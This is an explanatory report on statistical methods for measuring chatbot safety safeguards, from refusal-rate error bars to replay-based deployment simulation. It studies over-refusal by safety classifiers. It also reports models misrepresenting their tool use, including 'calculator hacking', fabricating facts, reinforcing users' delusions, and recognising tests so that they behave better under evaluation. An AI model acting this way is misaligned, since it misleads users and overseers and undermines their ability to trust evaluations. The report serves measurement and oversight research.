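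That verdict depends on how one analyses the 19 refusals. Sharma and colleagues calculated their error bars with the standard formula for a single proportion. If the two refusal rates came from separate samples of 5,000, and the unguarded model refused 1 per cent of conversations, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would range from a fall of 0.05 percentage points to a rise of 0.80. The developer would need about 12,800 conversations per arm to detect a true rise of 0.38 points with 80 per cent power.

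But a developer can run the classifiers on the same replies that the unguarded model gave. Blocking can then only add refusals, so all 19 extra refusals would be replies that the classifiers blocked. If the classifiers made no difference to the refusal rate, the chance of 19 changes all going in the same direction would be about 1 in 260,000. The interval for the increase would run from about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, which would be clear evidence that refusals had increased. If the model instead wrote a new reply for each system, random differences between the replies would add back some of the noise. With either method, a rise of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 more refusals per million conversations.

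*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of the successor system. The system ran in "shadow" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording which queries it would have refused. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. The paper gives neither the number of queries nor a confidence interval, but a month of traffic on a popular product probably leaves little sampling error. With a million independent queries, the interval would run from 0.046 to 0.054 per cent. The 0.05 per cent includes any dangerous queries that the system was right to flag, so the share of harmless queries flagged may be lower.

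Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. This comparison is much less certain than the 0.05 per cent itself. The old test counted conversations and the new one counted queries, and a conversation with many queries has more chances of a refusal. The tests also used different models and covered different periods, and the old figure is for chemical weapons only. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved version of the original system had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073 per cent for a newer implementation of the original design. Against these three baselines, 0.05 per cent is a fall of 87, 97 and 32 per cent respectively. Two intermediate designs in the same paper had lower refusal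 rates, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent.

Some companies deliberately leave out estimates of uncertainty. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial system that reviews the decisions of an older risk-control model. On traffic at the scale of a hundred thousand users, the system released legitimate cases equal to 20 per cent of the older model's false positives. The paper omits absolute volumes and confidence intervals "for compliance", so readers can't tell how precise the 20 per cent is. It does say that this evidence is meant to confirm that the system works in production, not to measure the size of its effect.

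### Whether users prefer replies without safety summaries

The safety summaries that OpenAI announced in May 2026, which carry warning signs into later conversations, could also make the model needlessly cautious. OpenAI reports that in internal testing, ordinary replies remained broadly comparable and users showed "no meaningful user preference" between replies with and without the summaries. It doesn't say how many comparisons people made, who made them, how large a preference would have counted as meaningful, or what the confidence interval was.

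The number of comparisons determines how large a preference the test could have missed. If people choose between two replies and split evenly, the standard error of the share preferring either one is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. The table assumes that comparisons are independent and that people cannot call a draw.

| Comparisons | 95 per cent interval around a 50–50 result | Preference detected with 80 per cent power |
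|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 64% to 36% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 54.4% to 45.6% |
| 10,000 | 49% to 51% | 51.4% to 48.6% |
| 100,000 | 49.7% to 50.3% | 50.4% to 49.6% |

A tie in 100 comparisons would be compatible with 60% of people preferring the old replies, while a tie in 10,000 would rule out any preference stronger than about 51% to 49%.

Even that could hide a serious problem for a few people, because OpenAI uses the summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If they affected 1 per cent of everyday chats and made all of those replies worse, people would still choose at random in the other 99 per cent, so only 50.5 per cent overall would prefer the replies without summaries. Detecting such a small difference would take about 78,000 comparisons. If OpenAI compared only the chats in which a summary had changed the reply, six consecutive choices against the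 summaries would be statistically significant.

Those chats matter most because the harm would fall on particular people. Someone who talked about suicide last week and now asks an innocent question about a painkiller might get a guarded answer, while everyone else would notice no change.

OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That average could mean that nearly all of them contained small errors or, if the scale runs from 1 to 5, that one in six got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because the summaries affect how the model treats someone in later conversations, and the distribution of scores would distinguish the two cases.

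In offline tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI gives no base rates or confidence intervals for these figures, and has not published a live experiment that shows how often the summaries improve replies to real users.

### Measuring people instead of replies

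OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had reduced inadequate replies by 65 to 80 per cent, but counts of replies can't show whether people end up better off. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion chatbots, found that users with more flagged interactions did not necessarily have worse mental-health trajectories, so a company that wants to measure distress has to follow users over time.

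OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of 981 people, who used ChatGPT for four weeks and produced more than 300,000 messages. According to OpenAI's *Affective Use Study*, the researchers registered their plan in advance and wanted to identify the effects of features such as the model's personality and the mode of interaction. Participants reported how lonely they felt, how much they socialised with real people, and whether they had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot or used it in problematic ways. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

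The trial was also too small to rule out modest effects. A trial that split 981 people into two equal groups would have 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. Using more groups makes a comparison between any two less sensitive, although adjusting for participants' answers at the start can recover some precision. Most safeguards would have a far smaller average effect. One that improved the wellbeing of 1 user in 100 by one standard deviation, without affecting the rest, would raise the average by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that with the same power would take about 157,000 people in each group, or fewer if researchers could recruit mainly people the safeguard was likely to help.

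Everyone in this trial used ChatGPT, so it could not show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group and found no significant overall effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student felt less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But with about 99 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between the chatbot and the journal, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the chatbot.

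Researchers can make such effects easier to detect by controlling what people talk about. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Over three weeks, those with an AI had 12 conversations in which they asked for advice on a personal matter chosen from a list of 16 prompts. The researchers picked situations in which uncritical approval could do real damage, so the sycophantic AI had many chances to affect people. Advice of this kind would make up only part of ordinary use, so the average effect there would probably be smaller.

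The trial measured how sycophancy affects people after they close the chat, which OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had not done. The paper's title gives the main conclusion, that talking to other humans came to feel harder and less rewarding. However, the three primary outcomes were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and self-enhancement (the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light), not satisfaction with social life. The researchers also measured many secondary outcomes, which raises the risk of a chance finding. A new trial with social satisfaction as its primary outcome would give stronger evidence.

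These trials varied the kind of chatbot people used, or whether they used one, and none tested a safeguard like those in commercial products. *Safety Nudges* (2026) came closer, with a browser extension that showed warnings about risks inside ChatGPT and Claude while people used them for their own purposes. The study compared participants' behaviour across weeks, but their tasks may also have changed over that time, and they may have become more careful because they knew researchers were studying chatbot risks. The researchers therefore describe the changes without claiming the warnings caused them. They could have avoided this problem by hiding the warnings from a random half of the participants throughout, while the extension silently recorded when it would have shown one.

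## Comparing a system before and after a change

Many safeguards never go through a randomised experiment because the developer releases them to everyone at once. A company that believes its new model answers suicidal people better won't want to leave half of them with the old one, and lawsuits or press coverage may add pressure to launch quickly. The developer can then only compare the deployment metric before and after the launch.

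The change in a metric after a safeguard is introduced equals the safeguard's effect only if the metric would otherwise have stayed the same. The developer can't check this without a control arm. Any change that the safeguard did not cause is drift, which can come from new users, events in the news or changes in how the developer measures harm.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025. On 27 October it published estimates of how much less often the updated model's replies in real use fell short of OpenAI's standard than those of the version released on 15 August. It also estimated how many people have such conversations.

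| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in inadequate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies (psychosis or mania) | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so by Platformer's calculation 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding their sizes would count some people twice.

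OpenAI's warning about small differences in measurement applies to these shares too. If its detector began wrongly flagging another 0.02 per cent of users, the estimate for psychosis and mania would rise by 160,000 people even though nobody's health had changed. OpenAI also says its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and methods, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

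The announcement gives no confidence intervals, number of graded conversations from real use or dates for the periods compared. The missing sample sizes are probably the least serious problem. By the formula for rare events, detecting a 65 per cent fall takes only about 25 inadequate replies in the earlier period, if they come from different users and the grader is accurate. OpenAI also reports no control group that kept the old system through October, which is more serious because grading more replies cannot make up for it.

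OpenAI was also changing how it routed conversations. According to an overview of its safeguards from the same month, its router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models and would now send many of them to GPT-5 Instant. The updated model may therefore have received a different mix of conversations from its predecessor. If the added conversations were easier to answer well, GPT-5 Instant's failure rate would have fallen even without new training.

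Companies also choose what to publish. Irina Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former leader of safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and its May 2026 announcement of safety summaries gave no new estimates for real use, so outsiders can't tell whether the October improvement lasted.

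### Real use and deliberately hard tests

OpenAI also ran old and new models on sets of difficult conversations. Drift in usage can't affect these comparisons, because both models answer the same messages. The next table shows how much inadequate replies fell according to each method. The first two columns compare the October model with the August one, and the last compares the October model with the older GPT-4o.

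| Subject | Real use | Hard tests, automated grader | Hard tests, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The hard tests can't confirm the estimates for real use. OpenAI says that error rates on them do not represent average traffic, where most conversations are easier. An update could fix the hardest cases but not common, milder faults, or do the reverse.

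OpenAI's tests also favour a new model because OpenAI built them from cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Suppose two models are equally safe, each failing on 100 of 10,000 possible messages, but not the same 100. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model fails every message and the new one fails about one in 100. The new model therefore seems to have removed 99 per cent of the problem. A fairer test would also include messages on which the new model fails.

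In an independent evaluation, Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants. GPT-4o and two other models from the same period reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of these conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2 to 36 per cent. The evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of the October update, but together with OpenAI's own tests it makes a real improvement very likely. The size of the improvement in ordinary use remains uncertain.

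### How much rates move under the same model

Drift can be large. Williams and colleagues found that, in the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within a single deployment than between adjacent ones. They used weekly rates, dropped weeks with unusually few conversations, and left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

OpenAI's updates to its system prompts may explain part of this movement. Such an update makes it harder for a developer to measure the effect of one safeguard, as a news story does, but the developer can look up the update's date.

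Chance explains another part. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A misbehaviour with a rate of 20 per 100,000 would appear about five times in a typical week, and chance alone could easily make the weekly count range from 2 to 9. A developer can estimate how much of the variation is drift by subtracting the part that chance should produce:

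drift variance = variance of the weekly counts − average weekly count

If the counts average 400 and have a variance of 2,000, the drift variance is 1,600. Its square root is 40, so the rate typically drifts by about 10 per cent from its average. This calculation assumes events are independent and each week has the same number of graded turns.

Suppose a company reports that unsafe replies fell by 10 per cent after a launch, which is a 1.11-fold change. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes between adjacent models across nine kinds of forbidden content. The median was about 1.5-fold, and 24 were larger than 1.11-fold. These changes reflect both chance and real differences between models. But if rates in the median category vary even more while the model stays the same, a 10 per cent fall after a launch is weak evidence that the launch caused it.

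The falls that OpenAI reported in October 2025 are much larger. A 65 per cent fall is a 2.9-fold change, and none of the falls among the 27 was bigger than 2.5-fold. The 27 come from OpenAI's Thinking models and mostly concern other harms, so they are only a rough guide. Still, drift alone is unlikely to explain a 2.9-fold change.

### Why more data doesn't help

A before-and-after estimate contains two errors, one from counting a limited number of events and one from drift. If they are independent and each averages zero, the expected squared error is:

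total error = sampling variance + drift variance

Grading ten times as many replies cuts the sampling variance to a tenth. The drift variance stays the same because the extra replies come from the same two periods. If a celebrity's suicide was in the news in the week after the launch, grading a million replies from that week would make the estimate more precise, but the before-and-after difference would still include any effect of the news.

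The next table gives the smallest fall that a developer could detect with 80 per cent power, first with chance error alone and then with drift that has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the old rate.

| Events before the change | Chance alone | Chance and drift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 28% |

The last column doesn't fall below 28 per cent because drift alone gives a standard error of 10 per cent, and an effect has to be at least 2.80 times the standard error to be detected. Even with unlimited data, the developer would need drift of no more than about 3.6 per cent to detect a 10 per cent improvement.

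An analyst who ignores drift will get more false positives as the sample grows. With 10 per cent drift and 1,000 events in each period, an ordinary test would show a significant change after about 42 per cent of launches of a useless safeguard. With 10,000 events in each period, the figure rises to about 78 per cent. The safeguard would appear to work in half of those cases and to do harm in the other half.

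Comparing longer periods averages out brief disturbances, such as a week of news coverage, but it also gives the mix of users more time to change. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million by February 2026. If the new users had half the harm rate of existing users, the overall rate would have fallen by about 6 per cent even with no new safeguard.

### Interrupted time series

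If the metric was already falling before the launch, a before-and-after comparison includes the continuing fall in the safeguard's estimated effect. Suppose unsafe replies decline by 0.1 per 100,000 turns every week, from 6.0 to 5.1 over ten weeks. The developer then launches a safeguard that has no effect, and the decline continues from 5.0 to 4.1 over the next ten weeks. The ten-week average falls from 5.55 to 4.55, an apparent improvement of 18 per cent.

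An interrupted time series allows for such a trend. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise. The analyst computes the metric for every week and fits one line to the weeks before the launch and another to the weeks after it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) give the equation, which in plain notation is:

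rate in week t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × after + β3 × (t − launch week) × after

"After" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. β0 is the starting level and β1 is the weekly trend before the launch. β2 is the sudden change in level at the launch, and β3 is the change in the trend afterwards. In the example, β1 is −0.1 and both β2 and β3 are zero, so the analysis correctly finds no effect.

The analyst should decide before looking at the data whether to expect a sudden step, a gradual change or both. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) describes this decision as essential but often omitted by researchers. Otherwise the analyst can try several shapes and report the one that makes the safeguard look best.

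Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring weeks and halves with each further week, the average of a long series is about as precise as the average of a third as many independent weeks. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* notes that the analysis usually needs an additional adjustment for autocorrelation.

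Estimating a trend also makes the estimated step less precise. The August version of GPT-5 Instant was in use for seven weeks before the October update. With seven weekly figures on each side and independent weekly errors, the estimated step would be about twice as noisy as a simple difference between averages.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the launch. A steady change in the user base before and after the launch becomes part of the trend and does not bias the estimate. A news story or a sudden influx of users in the launch week produces a step in the data that becomes part of the safeguard's estimated effect.

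A new grader or taxonomy can also change the measured failure rate. Suppose the old definition finds 1,000 conversations about distress, 200 of which contain an inadequate reply. A broader definition adds 500 milder conversations, 25 of which contain an inadequate reply. The failure rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent although the model has not changed. Regrading both periods with the same grader and taxonomy prevents this, if the developer has stored the old conversations. Williams and colleagues similarly recomputed GPT-5's scores on hard tests because OpenAI had changed its graders since the original system card.

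Outsiders usually can't regrade the conversations, so they depend on companies to keep definitions stable. According to epocrates, a medical information service, McBain and colleagues (2026) propose standard reporting that separates crises, requests for clinical help and broader emotional conversations, partly so that researchers can track changes as models and policies evolve.

### Difference-in-differences

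A comparison group can remove drift that affects everyone. Suppose a developer launches a safeguard in some countries and not yet in others, and counts unsafe replies per 100,000 turns:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the safeguard | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Countries without it | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change without the safeguard from the change with it. The estimated effect is −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4, because a fall of 0.2 also occurred without the safeguard.

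The two groups can start at different levels, but they need to have parallel trends, which means that without the safeguard both would have changed by the same amount. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) calls this the key assumption of the method. A news story that upsets people equally in both countries doesn't bias the estimate, but the suicide of a celebrity known in only one of them does. The effect of a new grader cancels out only if it changes the counts equally in both groups, which is unlikely if the grader has improved mainly in English. User growth can also differ between the groups. Raicu cites an OpenAI figure from May 2025 that ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, so a comparison between rich and poor countries would be hard to defend.

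Trends can be parallel in percentages without being parallel in absolute numbers. If the rate of unsafe replies drops by 10 per cent everywhere, it falls by 2 in a country that started at 20 per 100,000 turns and by 0.5 in a country that started at 5. If only the first country had a safeguard, it would seem to prevent 1.5 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns even if it had no effect. Using the logarithm of the rate avoids this error, but the analyst has to decide which kind of parallel trend is more plausible.

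A developer that launches everywhere could instead compare the targeted harm with one that the update should not affect, but such a harm may be hard to find. The October update was about mental health and emotional reliance, but scores on OpenAI's hard tests improved in 12 of the 13 categories of forbidden content. Failures on sexually exploitative content, for example, fell from 21.5 to 9.0 per cent. If rates in real use moved in the same way, subtracting the change in another category would remove part of the update's effect.

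Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the launch. This can't prove that they would have stayed parallel afterwards, but it suggests how large any departure might be. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes a rule from Rambachan and Roth (2023) that assumes drift between the groups after the launch is at most M times the largest drift before it. Suppose the gap between the two groups of countries never changed by more than 0.3 from one period to the next before the launch. If M is 1, the true effect lies between −0.7 and −0.1, ignoring chance. If M is above 1.33, the range includes zero.

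Published effects can lose significance under much smaller departures. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) applies this check to the estimated effect of Google's AI search on Reddit activity. The effect on daily comments stops being significant when M exceeds 0.30, and the effect on the number of daily commenters stops being significant when M exceeds 0.50. Drift less than a third as large as the groups had already shown could therefore account for the result on comments.

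### Staggered rollout

A developer that wants everyone to have the safeguard soon can still launch it in stages. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) defines staggered adoption as a design in which groups start treatment at different times and then keep it. For example, the developer could divide countries into five groups and give the safeguard to one more group every two weeks. At each stage, it would compare the change in the newest group with the change in the groups still waiting, then average the results.

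Launching on several dates makes it less likely that a coincidence will be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. A news story may fall in the same week as one launch, but unrelated stories are unlikely to coincide with all five. If the developer randomizes the order, the rollout becomes an experiment on groups of countries, and any difference in their underlying trends is due to chance. The trends probably won't be parallel if the developer starts with the countries where harm is rising fastest.

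*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) extends the parallel-trends assumption to groups that adopt at different times. It also lists "no anticipation" among the usual assumptions, which here means that the safeguard must not affect people before they receive it. Press coverage of the first launch could violate this assumption if it led people in countries still waiting for the safeguard to test how their chatbot talks about suicide.

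The comparison has to be with groups still waiting for the safeguard, because comparing with groups that already have it can give misleading results. Suppose the safeguard's effect grows over time, from −0.2 in a country's first two weeks to −0.6 in the next two. When the second group gets the safeguard, its outcome falls by 0.2, while the first group's falls by another 0.4. Subtracting the first group's change from the second's gives +0.2, so the safeguard appears to cause harm even though it helps in both groups.

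A staggered rollout can also reduce the error from drift by averaging over many countries, if they drift independently. Grading more turns in a single country would not reduce this error. With a drift of 10 per cent in each country, a comparison of 16 countries that have the safeguard with 16 that are waiting would have a drift error of 10 × √(2/16), or about 3.5 per cent. That is just small enough to detect a 10 per cent fall, provided that every country has enough events for chance to add almost no error. For a harm that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns, getting 10,000 events per country would require grading 200 million turns in each.

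## Replaying past conversations and estimating very rare outputs

A before-and-after comparison includes drift because the old and new models respond to different conversations. Replay avoids this by giving both models the same conversations. No user sees the new replies, so the developer can test a model before release and repeat the test as often as it likes.

### How deployment simulation works

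Williams and colleagues use replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people start using it. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including that message. This is the opening.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each opening, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
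3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions and records how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the real rates with the forecast.

Fixing the grader in step 4 stops the developer from changing its definitions once it knows the real rates.

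The study's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026, and the forecasts cover the 20 categories of misbehaviour in the earlier table of rates. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first forecast on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second forecast on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Their main results use the second forecast, which the real rates could not have influenced but which came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

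Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of replayed traffic as tests, compared with 99 to 100 per cent of traditional evaluations.

The samples include only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they leave out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people in crisis prefer temporary chats, the samples may miss some of the conversations that matter most.

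### Large changes and small ones

Williams and colleagues compared how well OpenAI's hard test prompts and the replays predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common with each new model. They could do this for nine categories and three models, which gives 27 comparisons.

| Change in the real rate | Replay predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
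| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay did much better on large changes, though part of its lead comes from one category. No model failed any of the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change three times, and each counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay gets 9 of 10 large changes right and hard prompts get 7 of 10, a gap that could easily be chance.

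For small changes, neither method did clearly better than guessing. Some of these changes may not have been real. For instance, the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, a difference of less than one reply in a sample of 200,000.

Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting its direction. The researchers compared their GPT-5.4 forecast with the assumption that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. The forecast was closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Over all 20 categories, the forecast was not significantly more accurate than the assumption of no change (p = 0.66).

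That overall test gives most weight to common misbehaviour, and the changes replay predicted in two categories nearly cancelled out. Replay predicted that lies about tools would triple from 65 to 198 per 100,000 turns, close to the actual new rate of 207. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000 turns, but they rose to 322.

In 6 of 9 categories, the forecast beat estimates based on hard prompts (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

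OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. A safeguard that reduces a harm's rate by a tenth changes it by a factor of only 1.11, so a developer can't detect the effect by comparing a forecast for the new system with the old system's real rate.

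### What caused the largest errors

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model misrepresents a calculation as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can go wrong because people's conversations have changed since the sample or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment:

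forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on old openings ÷ replay on new openings) × (replay on new openings ÷ real rate)

The first factor measures the shift in conversations, because both sides use the same model and replay conditions. The second measures the error from the replay environment, because both sides use the same model and conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking.

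The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a difference they have since fixed. They also suggest sampling openings from the most recent traffic, since usage drifts even while the model stays the same.

Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and websites, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated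 session 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in replayed and real GPT-5.4 sessions.

### How rare a new behaviour can be before an audit misses it

Grading counts only the behaviours the developer already tracks, so the developer also needs to know how common a new behaviour must be before an audit will find it. Williams and colleagues calculated this for their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after the release. They assumed the audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5 per cent, they required the chance of missing each one to be at most 0.5 per cent.

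If a behaviour has an expected count of λ, its actual count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. The threshold is the value of λ at which a count below ten has a probability of 0.5 per cent:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

The solution is λ = 20. Dividing by 700,000 gives 0.00286 per cent, or one case in 35,000 conversations. The expected count has to be twice the number of cases the audit needs, because otherwise chance could leave too few in the sample.

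The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, so under these assumptions none was more common than the threshold. The weakest assumption is that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times. If the audit needed 20 appearances to notice a behaviour, the expected number of appearances would have to be about 33, and the threshold would rise to 0.0048 per cent. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity comes from calculator hacking. The researchers found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

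A developer can count a known behaviour even if it appears fewer than ten times. But OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37 per cent chance of containing no cases.

Finding a behaviour also takes far fewer cases than measuring a change in it. With 20 expected cases under the old system, a developer could reliably detect only a fall of about 70 per cent or more.

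### Using replay to measure a small effect

Replay is better suited to comparing two versions of a system than to forecasting either one's real failure rate. If the replay environment inflates both versions' failure rates by half, the ratio between them is still correct. The ratio will be wrong if the environment affects the versions differently, as it might if the safeguard changed how often the model used a poorly simulated tool.

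Giving both versions the same openings also reduces the noise. Suppose each version writes one reply to each of n openings, with failure rates p1 and p2, and let c be the share of openings on which both fail. For rare failures, the variance of the difference between their rates is approximately:

variance = (p1 + p2 − 2c) / n

If each version were run on a different set of openings, the variance of the difference in failure rates would be (p1 + p2)/n. Running both versions on the same openings removes the noise from openings on which both fail, because those failures cancel in the difference.

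The gain from pairing depends on how predictable the failures are. Suppose 1 opening in 1,000 is risky, and the old version fails on 5 per cent of these while the new one fails on 4.5 per cent. The overall rate then falls from 5.0 to 4.5 per 100,000. The two versions seldom fail on the same opening, so pairing cuts the variance by only about 5 per cent. If the same overall rates came from 1 opening in 10,000, with failure rates of 50 and 45 per cent, pairing would cut the variance by 47 per cent.

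The developer can gain much more by replaying mainly the risky openings. In the first case, a live experiment would need about 30 million turns in each arm to detect the 10 per cent fall. Only about 30,000 of those turns would be risky openings, and the rest would add almost no information. A developer with 10 million logged turns and a good classifier could pick out the 10,000 risky ones and have each version answer them three times, which gives the 30,000 replies needed per version.

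Replay can produce more unsafe replies, unlike targeted labelling in a live experiment, because the model may fail the second or third time it answers the same message. Grading also becomes easier, because false alarms make up a small share of the flags when unsafe replies are common. The grader must still treat both versions' replies alike.

Repeated runs can't replace a varied set of openings. Suppose the safeguard's effect varies across openings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average improvement of 0.5 points. With 10,000 openings, this variation adds a standard error of 0.05 points. With 100 openings, each run 300 times, it adds 0.5 points, as much as the effect itself. The developer would then have a precise estimate of the safeguard's effect on those 100 openings but would know little about its effect on others.

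Because the classifier will miss some risky openings, the developer should also replay a sample of the remaining traffic and weight it, as in stratified sampling. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of skewed sampling as a future improvement, but they have not used it to measure the effect of a small safeguard.

### What replay leaves out

Deployment simulation replaces only one reply, so it doesn't capture how the user would react to the new one. A gentler reply might persuade someone to call a friend, for example, or a blunt refusal might make them rephrase the request as fiction. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But a simulated user can't show how a real person in distress would have responded.

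The opening also contains the old model's replies. Suppose a new model prevents crises by detecting distress in a user's first message and responding well. A replay that begins at the user's tenth message keeps nine replies from the old model, so it can't measure how often the new model would have kept conversations from becoming dangerous with better early replies. The new model may also repeat the old model's mistakes, for example by continuing to endorse a delusion that the old model had accepted.

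Past conversations can't show how people will use a new feature, such as a voice mode or a chatbot's ability to make purchases. Replay can show how a model talks about a crisis line, but not whether a break reminder ends a session or an alert reaches a parent, because those safeguards work outside the reply. Because no user reads the new replies, replay also provides no data on injuries or recovery.

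### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers usually have no access to a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations. One public collection, WildChat, contains about a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT models for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting rates differed from those in real ChatGPT use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the openings came from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

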